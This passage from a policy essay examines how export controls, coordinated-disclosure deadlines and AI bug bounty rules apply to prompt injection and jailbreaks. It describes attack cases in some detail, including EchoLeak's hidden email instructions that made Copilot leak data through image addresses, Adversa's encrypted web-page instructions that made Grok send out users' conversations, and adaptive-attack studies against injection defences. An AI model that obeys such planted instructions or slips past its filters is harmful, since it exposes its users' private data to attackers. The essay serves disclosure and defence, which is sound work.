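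Suppose a paper prints a sentence that is worded to get past an injection filter and makes an email assistant forward its user's password resets. If the sentence is software, the controls also require it to have been designed to defeat "protective countermeasures" or to avoid detection by "monitoring tools".

Protective countermeasures are techniques for ensuring that code executes safely, such as sandboxing. A model's safety training doesn't fit this definition well, because it affects what the model writes, not how the computer runs code. Monitoring tools watch system behaviour or the processes running on a device. A filter that checks an agent's actions comes close to that definition. A filter that only checks incoming text fits less well, although the definition includes firewalls, which also inspect incoming data.

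The sentence must then either take or change data, or alter a program's normal course so that it runs instructions from outside. Forwarding password resets takes data. Prompt injection may not meet the second test, though the wording seems to describe it, because the assistant's program may be running exactly as its developers wrote it while the model reads the attacker's text. Ruohonen and Kimppa's difficulty with SQL injection is greater here, because a language model has no separate channel for commands.

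Most jailbreaks are further from the definition. They usually get the model to compose text, and if that counted as extracting information from a computer, so would every chatbot answer. A prompt that got an agent to break out of a sandbox and copy files would be much closer.

None of this would stop the paper. Even if the sentence were intrusion software, the list doesn't control intrusion software itself, and BIS confirms that unpublished exploits aren't controlled either. Once published, the sentence is outside the rules altogether, so its author doesn't need ACE or the disclosure exclusion, or to settle whether English can be software.

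### A dataset of attack examples

Like the prompts in it, a dataset of prompts isn't a program. Even if each prompt were software, the dataset would be a collection of exploits, which the list also leaves uncontrolled. Nor is it a controlled tool, because it doesn't generate attacks, deliver them or direct them after delivery. The closest comparison is a collection of malware samples, which the Wassenaar Arrangement listed as uncontrolled.

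BIS defines technology as information "necessary" for developing an item, and a dataset of a few hundred thousand prompts, many of which fail, would rarely be necessary for writing another prompt. Someone could still argue that the dataset is technology, because an engineer can study it or train a model on it to produce new attacks. Notes explaining why each attack succeeds would be closer to controlled know-how.

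The argument has no practical effect on an open dataset, such as the one Damianakis and Psounis assembled, because the dataset is published. It could matter for a gated dataset with detailed notes. ACE would still cover most people who asked for the dataset, but the owner would need to know where they were and whether they worked for a government.

### A program that generates attacks

An attack generator is certainly software, and it is the item most likely to need a licence. The entry covers software "specially designed" to generate intrusion software, so the generator doesn't have to defeat any protection itself. Whether it is covered depends on the prompts it writes. If those prompts are software, and are meant to evade monitoring and take data, the generator fits the entry closely. A generator that only gets chatbots to write offensive text probably doesn't fit it.

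"Specially designed" excludes general-purpose products. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, whose signal someone could use to detonate explosives, though it isn't specially designed for that. The exclusion would similarly cover an ordinary chatbot that can write injections on request, but not a tool that a company has built and tuned to write them.

According to the FAQs, BIS doesn't control vulnerability scanners, which find weaknesses without exploiting them. A program that only measures how often a model refuses harmful requests resembles one of these scanners. BIS would control some commercial tools for "jailbreaking" phones, which means removing the maker's restrictions on what the owner can install, if the tools are specially designed to deliver exploits. If such a tool were publicly available, it would be outside the rules.

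The same goes for an attack generator that anyone can download. If a company sells it, or a laboratory gives it only to vetted researchers, as with the generator from *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, the exclusion for published material no longer applies. Under American rules, ACE would then allow most transfers to private recipients outside the D:1 and D:5 countries, but not a transfer to a government laboratory in China.

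BIS treats a program that is itself intrusion software as uncontrolled, even if it also generates or delivers other intrusion software. If prompts are software, a self-spreading injection, which makes an infected assistant write and send more injections, might therefore escape a control that catches a tester's generator, even though the injection is more dangerous.

### Private help for a foreign client

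Suppose a Chinese airline that is 30% state-owned hires Maya to test its booking assistant for prompt injection. American export rules don't control services, and running tests from a server in Boston exports nothing, so Maya can do the work. But she has to think about what she gives the airline.

She will want to explain which attacks succeeded and how they work. Her explanation is controlled only if prompts are software, and even then only some of it may be technology for developing intrusion software. Sharing that part with the airline's engineers is vulnerability disclosure, because they are responsible for repairing the assistant and she is helping them do it. According to BIS, the technology exclusion for such disclosure applies to every kind of recipient, so the state's share in the airline makes no difference.

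The definition requires the exchange to be for the purpose of "resolving the vulnerability", which fits prompt injection badly. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely, and Maya might only be able to advise the airline to stop the assistant from issuing refunds without human approval. The exchange should still qualify, because the definition depends on her purpose rather than her success, but BIS's answers don't cover flaws that nobody can remove.

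If Maya also leaves the airline a copy of her unpublished attack generator, the exclusion no longer helps, because it doesn't cover software. ACE doesn't help either, because the state's share in the airline makes it a government end user. So she would need a licence if the generator is a controlled tool. A Chinese bank could receive the same program under ACE.

Training can also affect whether a licence is needed. BIS says that the exclusions can cover exercises in finding and repairing flaws, but not lessons in exploiting them that are meant to support offensive operations. It also warns that a company training private defenders in a D:1 country may need a licence if that country's officials attend, so someone in Maya's position would have to check who was attending.

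### Effects on research and on spyware

The 2017 amendments and ACE removed most of the licensing requirements that researchers had feared. Researchers can report a flaw in confidence, discuss it with most foreign colleagues and students, and publish what they find. The United States did this mainly by considering the recipient and the purpose, and Anderson and his co-signatories had recommended a similar approach in 2015.

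Narrowing the controls produced a rule that is hard to read. Several commenters told BIS that people would struggle to understand it, and the FAQs run to 18 pages. A researcher has to know the recipient's country, employer and purpose, and may also have to classify the material. Someone without a lawyer might still decide not to send an email that the law allows, as Willcox seems to have done in Britain with his exploits.

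ACE also exists only in US law. Researchers elsewhere have the Wassenaar exclusion for disclosure, but any wider exemption has to come from their own governments. The exclusion would cover an explanation Willcox sent to Microsoft so that it could fix the problem, but not one he sent to another researcher out of shared interest.

Spyware sales were the original reason for the controls, and the narrower wording still covers the console an agency uses to run its spyware. The ACE exception is little use to anyone selling such a console, because police normally put spyware on a phone without its owner's consent, and a seller who knows this can't use the exception, whichever government is buying. American controls on eavesdropping equipment, which BIS left in place, may also require a licence.

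It is much less clear whether governments have used these powers to restrain the trade. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the Wassenaar lists as standards that states can use to control transfers of commercial intrusion tools, and notes that European Union law makes the lists directly binding on member states. A government can therefore refuse a sale, but we can't tell from this how often governments do refuse, or whether the buyers then find another supplier. The companies at the centre of the original scandal, Hacking Team and the makers of FinFisher, were European, so American licensing reforms would have had little effect on their sales.

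## Does the software rule of reporting first and publishing later suit prompt injection?

American export rules let Maya explain a flaw privately to the people responsible for fixing it. Security researchers usually do this before they publish, and many AI vendors ask people who find prompt injections to do the same. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, developed around flaws that a vendor can repair, which is true of only some prompt injection flaws.

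### From private report to public advisory

Suppose Maya privately sends the Dutch company a description of the flaw she found in its pump controller, with enough detail to reproduce it. The company confirms receipt, checks the flaw and agrees on an embargo with her, then writes and tests a fix. Once customers can install the fix, the company publishes an advisory that names the vulnerable versions, and Maya is free to publish her own account. The flaw also gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. One international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, covers how companies receive reports and publish advisories, and another, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how they investigate and repair flaws.

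The company might also ignore her or keep asking for extensions. Deadlines guard against this. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC will negotiate the date, may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and makes exceptions where a repair requires changing an established standard. When it contacts a vendor itself, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from its first attempt, so a vendor can't delay the deadline by not answering.

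Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has a more generous *90+30 policy*. It gives vendors 90 days to release a patch and publishes the details 30 days after the patch comes out. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, though it may give a vendor that is nearly ready 14 more days. For flaws that attackers are already using, vendors get seven days instead of 90.

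Vendors of ordinary software mostly meet these deadlines. In early November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), a regularly updated tracker, listed 57 repaired flaws for 2026. About half the repairs took 42 days or less, and only three took more than 90. Six other reports were overdue, five of them about Google's Android system and Pixel phones.

The extra 30 days give users time to install the patch. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an earlier delay, when the maker of a component has a fix but the companies whose products use the component haven't yet passed the fix on. Since July 2025 the team has also announced the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires within a week of each report (Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*).

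Coordinated disclosure assumes that the flaw has an identifiable owner who can repair it, that the repair will last, so publishing the details afterwards does little harm, and that secrecy protects users in the meantime. The last assumption holds only if attackers don't already know about the flaw and an early warning wouldn't have helped users much.

### Preamble's report to OpenAI

OpenAI seemed clearly responsible for fixing the flaw that Preamble reported in May 2022, since GPT-3 was its model. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent further examples the next day and kept the report private for 142 days, longer than CERT/CC or Project Zero would normally have waited.

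OpenAI could make its own model harder to attack, but it couldn't fix other companies' similar models, which had the same weakness. Products built on GPT-3 were also vulnerable, and their developers would have to change them themselves. There was no patch to wait for, and four years later there still isn't a complete one.

Secrecy didn't last either, because other people had discovered the attack by the time Preamble published its report in September. Preamble said it published because prompt injection had been in the news and it wanted an accurate historical record. Its silence may have delayed some attacks, but nobody can tell how many. Developers who built on GPT-3 that summer also got no warning from Preamble, which they could have used to limit what their products let the model do.

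Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one general-purpose AI system is often present in others, and that researchers who do report a flaw may tell only one developer. They propose a coordination centre that would pass reports to everyone who has to act, including model developers, hosting services and app makers, and later to the public. CERT/CC does similar work when several software vendors share a faulty component, but a prompt injection report would have far more recipients.

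### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, fits the software pattern much better. Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and that Copilot might follow them when the employee later asked it a question. Copilot would then put confidential information into the address of an image, and the employee's software would send that address to the attacker when it tried to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything.

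According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the attack had to get the model to follow hidden instructions and also get past a filter for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a rule about which sites could supply images. Microsoft could therefore block the attack without making the model immune to hidden instructions.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
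|---|---|
| January | Aim builds a working demonstration and reports it to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft tries a first fix |
| May | Microsoft finds further problems, then deploys a fix on its own servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes an advisory and Aim publishes its research |

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said five months was very long for such a repair. He said it took that long partly because the flaw was new, so Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them (Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Project Zero's 90-day deadline would have passed by 1 May at the latest, before the full fix. Aim waited, and this seems to have worked. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and its public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no exploitation.

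Microsoft was clearly responsible for fixing EchoLeak, and secrecy probably protected users. Whether the fix lasted depends on how broadly the flaw is defined. Microsoft closed the route that Aim had found, but in August 2026 other researchers got Copilot to leak a password from a user's inbox, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026). Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. Each product had access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. A vendor can remove any of the three, but if it blocks only one way of sending data out, attackers can look for another.

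Gruss worried most about similar flaws in other companies' agents. An embargo agreed with Microsoft alone did nothing to protect their users.

### Adversa's report to xAI

In 2026 the security company Adversa AI found a comparable flaw in xAI's assistant Grok. According to *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), an attacker could put instructions on a web page, encrypted so that filters couldn't read them. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, it decrypted the instructions, treated the result as trustworthy and sent the attacker the user's name, rough location and messages from the conversation.

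Adversa reported this to xAI and to its bug bounty programme on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix and didn't answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August. Adversa published its findings the next day, 78 days after the report, but withheld the text of the attack. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days and Project Zero after 90.

Other researchers have had similar trouble with xAI. In Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a researcher describes answering the company's questions for weeks. It then closed all of his injection reports as "Informational", and he published them.

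Grok's flaw was one vendor's responsibility, and Adversa AI thought the product could be repaired without a better model. It advised companies that run agents to keep outside text away from tools and passwords, and to require confirmation before an agent contacts a new address. The vendor's response failed, and disclosure deadlines exist for that situation. Without a deadline, Adversa could have waited indefinitely while Grok users went on summarising web pages without knowing the risk.

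Adversa also used the technique as a jailbreak against Google's Gemini. It didn't report this to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, but the attack's success rate fell sharply over the summer anyway. Adversa couldn't tell whether Google had changed its filters, the model or both. A finder who has promised to stay silent until the vendor fixes a flaw may therefore not know when they can publish, because the attack may only work less often and the vendor may never announce a fix.

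### Bargury's comparison with malware

Security researcher Michael Bargury objects to vendors asking for private reports of every successful injection. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, on his blog mbgsec, he argues that private disclosure helps when somebody can fix the flaw, but that nobody can fix prompt injection, because after a vendor blocks one prompt another turns up, often on the same day. He adds that if the vendor then calls the flaw fixed, users wrongly believe they are safe.

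Bargury sees injection as the result of a design choice. An attacker who takes control of an agent can make it do anything it can do for its user, so vendors have to trade usefulness against risk. He thinks users can't judge that trade-off unless they see vivid examples of what could go wrong.

Bargury then compares injections to malware. Any general-purpose computer can run malicious programs, and security teams don't report each new one to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. They share it publicly as fast as they can so that others can recognise it. Bargury wants security teams to treat injections the same way and to reserve private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture.

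The comparison with malware is the weakest part of this argument. As Bargury himself notes, security teams usually publish a malware file's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the file without containing it. A hash wouldn't work for a prompt, because changing a single comma produces a different hash. To share an injection in a useful form, teams generally have to publish the attack itself.

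Malware samples also tend to come from attacks that have already happened, so at least some criminals have them. An injection that a researcher has just written may be new to every attacker. The comparison therefore supports immediately publishing injections found on live web pages, but it applies much less to those researchers invent.

Bargury's point about false reassurance is stronger. After EchoLeak, a company that heard only that Microsoft had fixed the flaw might have given Copilot more access to its files, even though the model could still follow instructions in an email. An advisory can prevent this mistake by stating which attack route the vendor has closed and which risk remains.

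### Blocking a class of attacks from a few examples

Google also says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks partly because fixing them takes long-term work. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, disagree. They argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They want a limited embargo, during which an independent organisation modelled on CERT/CC would alert every affected developer.

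Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested such methods in *Rapid Response*. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations per strategy, and the team used these to train a filter that checks users' requests. On average across three models, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of altered strategies it hadn't seen, such as ones that put the request in a different code, by 93.6%. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

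If one example can do this much, a private report helps even when the vendor can't eliminate the weakness, because the vendor can train its filter before attackers read about the technique. This favours a short embargo over immediate publication.

However, the researchers chose the altered strategies in advance. They didn't test the new filter against an attacker who could study it and keep trying until something got through, as Bargury expects attackers to do. The models they protected, such as GPT-4o, are also old now.

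The two sides are also discussing different attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are mainly concerned with jailbreaks that produce help with weapons or hacking, and a filter can check requests and answers for those subjects. An injection may contain an ordinary instruction, such as to forward an email or invite someone to a shared folder. The filter then has to determine whether the user wanted this, which may not be clear from the wording alone. A method that works well against dangerous jailbreaks may therefore be less effective against injections.

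### Defences against attackers who adapt

Recent experiments test what happens when attackers adapt to a defence. The best-known is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study of twelve published defences that Willison discussed. Two of the defences tried to keep the model focused on its user's request, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but a search that kept improving its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

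That study assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, but attacks that need less of it can also work. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that learned only whether each attempt had succeeded and made a small number of revisions. On one model, a filter built to detect injections stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adapted ones. Some defences that restrict what an agent may do held up much better. They don't have to recognise an injection, because they limit the agent to actions that fit the user's request. They work less well when the request is vague, as when a user tells an assistant to do whatever an email asks.

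Researchers who propose new defences have become more careful about what they claim. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to ignore injected text, claims protection only against fixed attacks. It also reports an adaptive attack that made no progress, but does not count this as evidence of safety because the attack had received no useful feedback to learn from.

The strongest recent evidence is *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They report that human attackers are finding fewer successful attacks in a large public competition, and that attacks reused from that competition now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then replaced the human attackers with sixteen AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios,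 the agents tried to make an assistant take an action unrelated to its task, such as recording health readings while booking a tutoring session.

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted, first 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted, all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 5% | 1% |

The attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon. Agents running on any of three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Argon in the first 150 attempts. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that injection is far from solved and that attacks improve as models do. They had switched off the defences that Google places around its models and asked only for harmless actions, so the figures overstate how easily someone could rob a Gemini user.

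Bargury is therefore right that nobody has fixed injection, if fixing means stopping it completely. But whether blocking one prompt does little, as he claims, depends on how easily an attacker can find another. Attackers have so many alternatives against Kimi K3 that keeping one wording secret protects almost nobody. Finding a working injection against Argon took a very capable attacker and often hundreds of attempts, so blocking even one can create substantial work for attackers.

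### How long an embargo should last

A vendor can fix a product's permissions and data flows by stopping an assistant from loading images from unknown sites, keeping text from strangers separate from private files, or having the assistant ask the user before sending anything. These changes can make attacks rarer and harder, but no vendor can yet remove the model's tendency to follow instructions in text it reads. An embargo is useful while the vendor is reducing the danger, but harmful if it prevents people from learning about a danger they could protect themselves against.

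| What the finder reports | What the vendor can do | What this implies for the embargo |
|---|---|---|
| A route for stealing data, or an action the agent takes without asking | Close the route or require consent | Keep details private until the fix works, with a deadline of about 45 to 90 days |
| A new technique that works on many agents | Add filters and restrict what agents may do | Tell all affected vendors at once and publish on a fixed date, fixed or not |
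| A new wording of a known injection | Add it to a filter's training data | A few days or weeks at most |
| The fact that models may obey text they read | Reduce the risk, but not remove it | None |
| A jailbreak that gives dangerous help | Train filters against its whole class | Keep details private while filters improve, with a date for publishing a general account |

The software deadlines need little change for the product flaws. Project Zero's extra 30 days are often unnecessary, because a vendor that runs an assistant on its own servers can protect all its users at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. The extra time still makes sense for agents and models that customers run on their own machines. It also allows time to warn other vendors with similar products. Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak, which was partly excusable because this kind of flaw was new, but vendors can no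 longer rely on that excuse.

For weaknesses in the model itself, the embargo needs a fixed end date. A researcher who promises to wait for a fix could stay silent for years, because a complete fix may never come. CERT/CC's rule of publishing whether or not a patch exists suits this case better, as does its practice of negotiating the publication date when a repair requires deeper changes.

A jailbreak can justify a longer embargo than an injection that is equally hard to fix. A user can protect herself from injection by not letting her assistant read strangers' emails, but only if she knows about the risk. The likely victims of a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon can't do anything with a warning, so secrecy harms them less. The embargo still needs a limit, because a vendor that can keep a report private forever has less reason to act on it.

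Project Zero's early notices could also help with injection, since people could switch off a risky feature while the vendor works on it. But the notices would have to be vaguer than users would like. In ordinary software, attackers learn little about how to exploit a product from its name. With injection, a notice that Grok leaks conversations when it summarises web pages with encrypted text would give a capable attacker most of the method.

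Some findings need two publication dates. Adversa's attack combined a flaw in Grok, which only xAI could fix, with a technique for getting instructions past filters that could also threaten other agents able to run code. Adversa published both on the same day. If it hadn't privately warned the makers of those other agents, they waited 78 days to learn of the technique because of xAI's silence.

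## Where can an attack be reported, and what may its finder publish afterwards?

A finder needs somebody to report to before an embargo can begin. Many AI companies accept reports of prompt injection but reject reports of jailbreaks, and the two that pay for the most dangerous jailbreaks require finders to sign a confidentiality agreement first. The channel a finder chooses therefore affects what she may publish and whether she may warn other companies whose models have the same weakness.

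### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the public reporting policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists for nine AI categories, leaving out companies that only put a chatbot on their website. They looked for each vendor's policy on its own site, through search engines and on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bug bounties for other companies. They sorted 422 passages about AI by theme. Two of them independently coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

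Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel that the team could find, not even an email address. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% took reports without paying. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and only seven explicitly refused reports of them. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept such reports, since the coding tool Cursor has repaired prompt injection flaws despite having such a policy.

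The figures for particular kinds of attack have a much smaller base. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies listed each kind as in or out of scope:

| Kind of flaw | Mentions in policies | In scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 (45%) |
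| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 (27%) |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 7 | 1 (14%) |

The ten mentions behind the 71% figure for injection come from at most ten vendors, under 4% of the sample, so the figure does not show that 71% of AI vendors accept injection reports. The jailbreaking figure is based on only 11 mentions, and one vendor changing its position would move it by nine percentage points. The gap between injection and jailbreaking is still wide enough to take seriously, and the vendors' own explanations support it.

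I trust the study's history of these policies less, because it dates Asana's acceptance of "prompt injection" to 2020, two years before Willison coined the term. The data end in August 2025, and several large vendors have changed their programmes since.

### Why vendors accept injections but not jailbreaks

As early as 2023, Google accepted reports of injections that victims cannot see and that change their accounts, but excluded getting a product to write forbidden or false content "in your own session". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* made the same distinction. If hidden text on the tomato page makes Ana's assistant forward her email, a stranger has stolen it, and it hardly matters to Google's security staff that he used English instead of code. Ana doesn't break into anyone's account by talking the assistant into writing something forbidden.

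Piao and colleagues found other reasons in vendors' policies. Eight vendors wanted evidence of a real security impact, seven considered the behaviour expected of a model, and five said such results are hard to reproduce. OpenAI wrote that model safety problems are not standalone flaws it can fix directly.

The own-session test works well for a jailbreak that produces rude limericks, but badly for one that helps someone make a weapon, because the victims are outside the session. The argument about repair doesn't cleanly separate jailbreaks from injections either, since nobody can completely fix injection. But an injection report usually identifies something specific to close, such as the image addresses through which Copilot leaked data.

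OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty follows this reasoning. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would accept injections in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. It excluded jailbreaks, though it may reward flaws case by case if they have a direct path to harm and a specific remedy. An injection must also work at least 50% of the time. This threshold saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that would be useful to criminals. If a criminal emailed 10,000 people an attack that worked on only 5% of their assistants, it would still hijack about 500.

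Press coverage of these rules can mislead finders into not reporting an eligible flaw. When Google opened a dedicated AI reward programme in October 2025, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that prompt injections were out of scope. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack and sent only content violations elsewhere.

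### Terms of the current programmes

OpenAI pays the most for a jailbreak and sets some of the strictest conditions. In July 2026, it made its biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a confidentiality agreement if accepted. In the previous round, participants had to find one prompt that got answers to all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions, each in a fresh chat, without triggering moderation (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). The agreement for that round covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

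Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons grew out of an invitation-only programme. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it hadn't yet released, and in 2025 its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced another round on unreleased safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the programme's terms, which forbid participants to disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent.

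Anthropic treats hacking jailbreaks quite differently. In 2026, it opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from Fable 5. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, saying Anthropic needed to show a credible process after the US government intervened over Fable 5. That may well be right, but the dangers also differ, because a software vendor can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model has found, and there is no equivalent fix to protect people from a pathogen.

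| Channel | Who may submit | May the finder publish? | May she tell other affected vendors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Only with OpenAI's consent | Unclear, because the agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic's bounty for weapons jailbreaks | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Yes, once the timing is agreed | Yes |
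| Google's feedback buttons and legal form | Any user | She signs no confidentiality agreement | Same |
| Meta | Its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | She signs no confidentiality agreement | Same |
| xAI's safety email address | Anyone | She signs no confidentiality agreement | Same |

Anthropic's general bug bounty also excludes jailbreaks, but its May 2026 policy gives an email address for reporting them. Finders of ordinary flaws must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before publishing, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it. Anthropic promises never to restrict finders from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. An earlier policy, which Anthropic (2026) closed that month, asked finders to send a separate report to every affected AI company. People who live in countries under US sanctions can't take part in either, so bug bounty rules exclude people in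 some of the same countries that export controls target.

The last three rows of the table offer a careful finder very little, although they look liberal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's channels. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which produced no acknowledgement. The other was a legal complaint form, and Google warns that it may not act on submissions. Neither had a place to explain how a jailbreak worked.

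xAI, now called SpaceXAI, at least has an inbox. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He was free to publish, as far as any agreement with xAI went, but publishing a working jailbreak of that kind would have been reckless when he had no idea whether anyone was fixing it.

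### The argument over confidentiality

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept some secrecy, because a criminal could use a jailbreak before the vendor has blocked it and because some outputs should stay private. They object that the agreements never expire and cover far too much. A participant can't tell the public that a company's safeguards failed, even after the company has fixed them. The terms also don't clearly let her warn a government, or another company whose model is vulnerable to the same attack.

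They also think the agreements drive away the people vendors need most. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in their essay why anyone would sign one just to tell a company what is wrong with it. Some finders post their jailbreaks on X instead. Anthropic itself has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market. But the essay's evidence that skilled testers are staying away is mainly comments on the forum Hacker News, which can't show how many people declined to apply.

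Vendors' case for secrecy is strongest for the model's output. Instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after the vendor fixes the flaw that exposed them, so a 90-day embargo on them would make no sense. Vendors who test unreleased safeguards also have an ordinary commercial reason to keep participants quiet until release.

Deciding whether to publish the method is harder. Even after a vendor has trained its filter on a jailbreak, the same wording may still work on a competitor's model, or on downloaded copies of an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. That is a reason to delay publication, but it is an equally good reason to tell the competitor. As with injections, secrecy protects more when working attacks are scarce. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Hiding a single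 jailbreak would do little to protect those two models, but it might help protect the other two a good deal.

I can't find a good safety reason to permanently hide the bare fact that someone broke a safeguard and the vendor then repaired it. A sentence such as "a tester bypassed the biology filter in June and the company blocked the method in July" would barely help an attacker, but it would make it much easier for customers and governments to judge how far to trust the filter.

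Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let finders publish a general account after a fix or a set period. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers. This is sensible, though someone will have to decide how much detail a general account may include. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want bounties to stay open all year and cover more kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two around one product.

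Google objects to the whole approach because it doesn't believe a reward programme suits problems that take long-term work to fix. The *Rapid Response* experiment gives some reason to doubt that all fixes are so slow. Even if Google is right, its objection only explains why it doesn't promise a quick fix or a reward. It could still give finders an address for reports, confirm that each report arrived and have a person read it.

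Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies stay silent about reports to limit their liability. Legal scholars have warned that a developer who records a risk may help future plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives companies a reason not to acknowledge reports. The essay shows that AI companies care about liability, since OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit it before walking back its support. But it doesn't show that any company ignored a jailbreak report for this reason, and an outsider couldn't distinguish this motive from a shortage of staff to answer reports.

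### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

A vendor that receives a jailbreak normally also grades its severity, often using criteria that the finder can't see. The grade can affect the reward and how urgently the vendor makes repairs. Vendors like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so they have a reason to grade low. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the companies still contest its severity ratings and set the timetable for repairs on their own.

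Anthropic has published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks used for hacking, which it developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic adds up four scores to reach a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. It may raise the result but may not lower it. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the grading stops at 0.

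One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

This is a reasonable way to measure harm, and an outsider can follow it, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The ban on lowering a grade applies only after someone at the company has chosen the four scores, and the most important score requires a judgement about what other models can already do. A vendor embarrassed by a jailbreak can use that judgement to give it a low grade without breaking any rule.

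Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want vendors to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in its published statistics. OpenAI's biology bounty leaves less room for dispute, because a prompt either succeeds on all five questions or doesn't, but OpenAI still decides how much to pay for a partial success.

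### One form for many recipients

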